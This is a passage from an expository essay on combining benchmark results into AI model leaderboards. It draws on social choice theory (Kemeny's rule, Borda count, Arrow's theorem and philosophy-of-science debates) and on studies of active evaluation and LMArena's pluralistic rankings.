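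If seven independent benchmarks each order a pair of models correctly with probability 0.6, the majority is right 71% of the time. If four of the seven always make the same mistakes, those four always form the majority, which is then right only 60% of the time, the same as a single benchmark.

The effect on Kemeny's rule can be larger. With the same probability of 0.6 and the seven benchmarks in the first section's table, the order C, B, A is 2.25 times as likely as B, A, C. But benchmarks 1 to 4 have identical results, and if they are one measurement repeated four times, we should count it once. The order C, B, A then disagrees with the four remaining rankings on 7 pairs, while B, A, C disagrees on only 3. That makes B, A, C about five times as likely as C, B, A, so C falls from first place to last.

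In their study of active evaluation, Lanctot and colleagues observe that tasks in large collections are often correlated, which makes some of the data redundant. Similar votes are not a problem in an election, because two people who vote the same way for the same reason are still each entitled to a vote.

The statistical argument also runs into difficulty when benchmarks measure different skills. A coding test and a translation test may rank two models differently and both be right. In that case their disagreement is not an error, and there may be no single true order for Kemeny's rule to estimate.

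### Missing scores

When a model has no score on a benchmark, usually nobody has run the test or the developer has not published the result, whereas a voter who leaves a candidate unranked may be expressing an opinion.

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) extends the Borda count to benchmarks with missing scores, with XTREME as one of its examples. For each benchmark, the method treats every complete ranking compatible with the known results as equally likely. Suppose a benchmark ranks A, B and C in that order and has no score for D. D could be in any of four positions, so A beats D in three of the four possible rankings, B in two and C in one. The expected Borda points are 2.75 for A, 1.5 for B, 0.25 for C and 1.5 for D.

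Any model without a score, such as D, gets the average number of points. This is a reasonable default if nothing else is known about D. But if D leads on every other benchmark, the average is too low, and if D comes last on the others, the missing score helps it. Item response theory would estimate D's missing score from its other scores.

### Choosing the next test

Unlike a missing vote, a missing benchmark result is often something an organiser can get by paying to run the benchmark. Lanctot and colleagues note that running one language model through HELM can cost thousands of dollars, so it matters which results the organiser buys first.

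Each round of their experiments consists of choosing a task and two agents, getting one noisy score for each agent, and updating the ranking. They judge a method by its average error over 10,000 rounds. The artificial data have eight agents and 50 tasks. Each task's true ranking is a random variation on one overall order, and each additional reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by φ, which is below 1. This is the error model behind Kemeny's rule, with φ = (1 − p)/p. The other data come from eight agents that played 57 Atari games.

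| Method | Pairs in the wrong order, artificial data (φ = 0.3) | Pairs in the wrong order, Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Representative tasks | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Averaging was the best method on the artificial data, where scores on every task come from the same range. It was among the worst on Atari, even though Lanctot and colleagues had rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 100. But the Atari results are biased toward Soft Condorcet Optimization, which approximates Kemeny's rule. Real games have no known true order, so the researchers used the Kemeny ranking of all 57 games as the reference.

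The first three methods in the table chose tasks at random, so their results don't show whether choosing carefully helps. The fourth estimates each task's ranking, picks a small set of tasks that represents the whole collection, and takes most of its samples from that set. When the rankings differed more between tasks (φ = 0.6), its error on a measure that focuses on the top three agents was 0.037, the lowest of the ten methods compared. The next best had an error of 0.046. The researchers tried eight settings for this method and kept the best, which probably makes it look somewhat better than it is. They also say that only a few of their methods adapted the choice of tasks, so the evidence that this saves money is still limited.

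### Does Arrow's theorem apply to evidence?

An election combines preferences, whereas a benchmark result is closer to evidence about what a model can do. Philosophers of science have debated whether Arrow's theorem applies to evidence. The debate starts with Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists choose between theories by several criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, and that there is no single algorithm for weighing them, so two scientists could weigh them differently and both be rational.

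Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats each criterion for choosing a scientific theory as a voter that ranks the theories. He argues that Arrow's conditions are as reasonable for theory choice as for an election, so the theorem should apply to any choice among three or more theories. This would mean that no algorithm for combining the criteria is acceptable, although Kuhn thought there were too many acceptable ones.

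One of the solutions Okasha considers is to let fit with the data be a dictator and use the other criteria only to break ties. He rejects this because data contain noise, and a theory that fits every observation usually fits the noise too. The same objection applies to a leaderboard that sorts by one benchmark. Making a benchmark a dictator is not unfair to anyone, but the ranking then reflects all of that benchmark's measurement errors.

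Okasha prefers Sen's solution, which is to use more information than rankings. Bayesian statistics does this when it multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability of the data under that theory. Stegenga, in a reply with the same main title, *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that this solution is convincing. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha agrees that it is not always available, but points out that two criteria need not share a scale. Ratios are enough if both measures are positive, which is when the geometric mean works.

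Another approach, taken in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, is to use grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking by median grade can satisfy Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But the grades must mean the same thing to everyone. If judges can have very different thresholds for "good", a closely related impossibility result applies. A leaderboard organiser would have to decide which score counts as "good" on each benchmark, which brings back the problem of comparing scores.

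### Criteria that cannot change their minds

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, objects instead to unrestricted domain, the requirement that a rule handle every combination of rankings. Unlike a voter's preferences, the ranking of theories by simplicity could not have been different, so a rule need not handle rankings that can never occur. In a small model of science with seven theories and two criteria, Morreau counts at most 511 possible combinations of rankings, whereas unrestricted domain would require a rule to handle more than 2.2 billion.

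In his 2015 reply, Okasha accepts that some criteria are fixed in this way but argues that the threat remains, because the impossibility also holds on many restricted domains. He reports a partial answer from John Weymark for two criteria without ties, one fixed and one free to vary. In that case, some rule meets Arrow's other conditions, but among any three theories, one criterion alone decides the order of at least one pair.

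Benchmarks fall somewhere between voters and a criterion such as simplicity. Apart from noise, a benchmark produces only one ranking of a given set of models, so Morreau's objection has some force for a leaderboard with a fixed list of models. But organisers apply the same rule to a changing list, and a second result of Morreau's matters more in that case.

It replaces IIA with a strong form of neutrality, under which the leaderboard must order A and B the same way as C and D if the benchmarks order the two pairs exactly alike. It also replaces unrestricted domain with richness, which requires that every possible pattern of rankings for three models occur for some three models in the domain. No rule on a rich domain can satisfy neutrality, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship together.

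Neutrality is questionable in science, where simplicity may deserve more weight in physics than in ecology. It is harder to reject for a leaderboard, because weights that changed with the pair of models would look like favouritism. Richness, which requires a table to contain every possible pattern of rankings for three models, is harder to defend. With seven benchmarks and no ties, there are 46,656 such patterns, not counting those that differ only in the models' names. A single table would need at least 67 models to contain them all, and many more if the benchmarks tend to agree. The theorem is therefore unlikely to apply to one short table, but it is a greater concern for a rule that has to cover years of new models and results.

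Weak Pareto is also harder to justify when the rankings are evidence than when they are preferences. If every voter prefers A to B, there is little reason to rank B above A. But a model may beat a better one on every benchmark because its developer trained it on the test questions.

### One ranking, several or none

If benchmarks measure different things, an organiser could refuse to merge them. One way to do this is to use Rodemann and Blocher's partial orders, which leave two algorithms unordered whenever the criteria disagree. These become less useful as criteria are added, because disagreement becomes more likely. If two equally good models each have an even chance of winning any given benchmark, independently of the others, the chance that one of them wins all seven is 1 in 64.

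Rodemann and Blocher measure how central each test problem's partial order is, rather than merging the orders into one. An order lies between several others if it contains every comparison they all share and each of its comparisons appears in at least one of them. Its depth, the measure of centrality, is roughly the share of suitably chosen small sets of orders whose members it lies between.

They tried this on three methods for training neural networks, comparing their speed and final performance on eight test problems. The most central order had a depth of 0.65. The least central, at 0.29, came from an older type of network trained on the text of *War and Peace*, where plain gradient descent beat two methods designed to improve on it. A benchmark designer who cares about modern networks might drop that problem. Measuring depth is therefore more useful for checking a collection of tests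 than for choosing a model.

Another option is to publish a ranking for each purpose. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* cites a system by Evan Frick and colleagues that produces a separate chatbot ranking for each prompt. This suits users who know what they need, but each ranking is based on less direct evidence, so noise affects it more.

The case for a single ranking is that many people need one model for mixed work and have to weigh the benchmarks somehow. If they care about one quantity, such as the share of their own questions a model will answer correctly, that quantity gives a complete order, even if nobody knows it exactly. Leaving two models unordered then expresses uncertainty about the order, which a margin of error can express more precisely. Naming only the best model is not an easy compromise, because similar impossibility results apply there under quite reasonable conditions, as Okasha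 notes.

A majority ranking is also possible more often than Arrow's theorem might lead one to expect. Gordienko and colleagues cite a sufficient condition that Sen published in 1966. If an odd number of metrics rank the models without ties, pairwise majority produces a full ranking whenever every set of three models includes one that no metric ranks first among the three, one that no metric ranks second, or one that no metric ranks last. With three metrics and three models, the only profiles that fail this condition are the 12 with a majority cycle.

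### When people cast the votes

People cast the votes on LMArena, so fairness to voters matters there in a way it doesn't for benchmarks. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* objects to the site's use of the Bradley–Terry model because the model gives each chatbot a single strength, as if all the votes came from one typical user.

The paper's example has six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in the reverse order. In another, every user's favourite is a, b or c, and f is everyone's fourth choice. For every pair of models, the same share of users prefers the first in both populations, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models a to f in both. The Borda count and Kemeny's rule don't distinguish the two populations either, since they use only these pairwise shares. But if users try the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favourite,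 while 40% of the first find only the three they like least.

The paper proposes a condition called local stability to prevent this. The top k models are locally stable if, for every model outside the group, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k of them. A ranking is locally stable if this holds for every k. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is more than a third, so the ranking fails. Moving f to second place would fix this, but 60% of users think f is the worst model, so readers could no longer take second place to mean second best.

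To build such rankings, the paper's main algorithm repeatedly looks for models that serve the users its earlier choices served poorly. Its proven guarantee for a top-k group is loose because it allows up to about 16/k of users to prefer some excluded model, which rules out nothing unless k is above 16. The guarantee for whole rankings is at least four times weaker.

The practical evidence comes from a simulation based on LMArena data for the site's top 20 models and 20 largest prompt categories, with a cluster of artificial users created around each category's own ranking. When users within a cluster were very similar (φ = 0.1), the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the condition for the top four and the top five. At φ = 0.5 it failed only for the top five, and at φ = 0.9 it passed throughout. The two new methods passed in every case. This shows that the problem can arise with realistic differences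 between categories, but not how many real users the current ranking serves badly. Each cluster represents a type of prompt, and one person may send several types. The new methods can't settle this with the existing votes, because they require control over which pairs of models each user compares.

We could apply the same condition to benchmarks. In the first section's table, the mean puts A and B in the top two, but C outscores both on four of the seven benchmarks. That is above the limit of one half, so the ranking is not locally stable. Leaving C out of the top two is unfair to users if most of them need the skills those four benchmarks test, but not if the four are versions of one test that few users care about.
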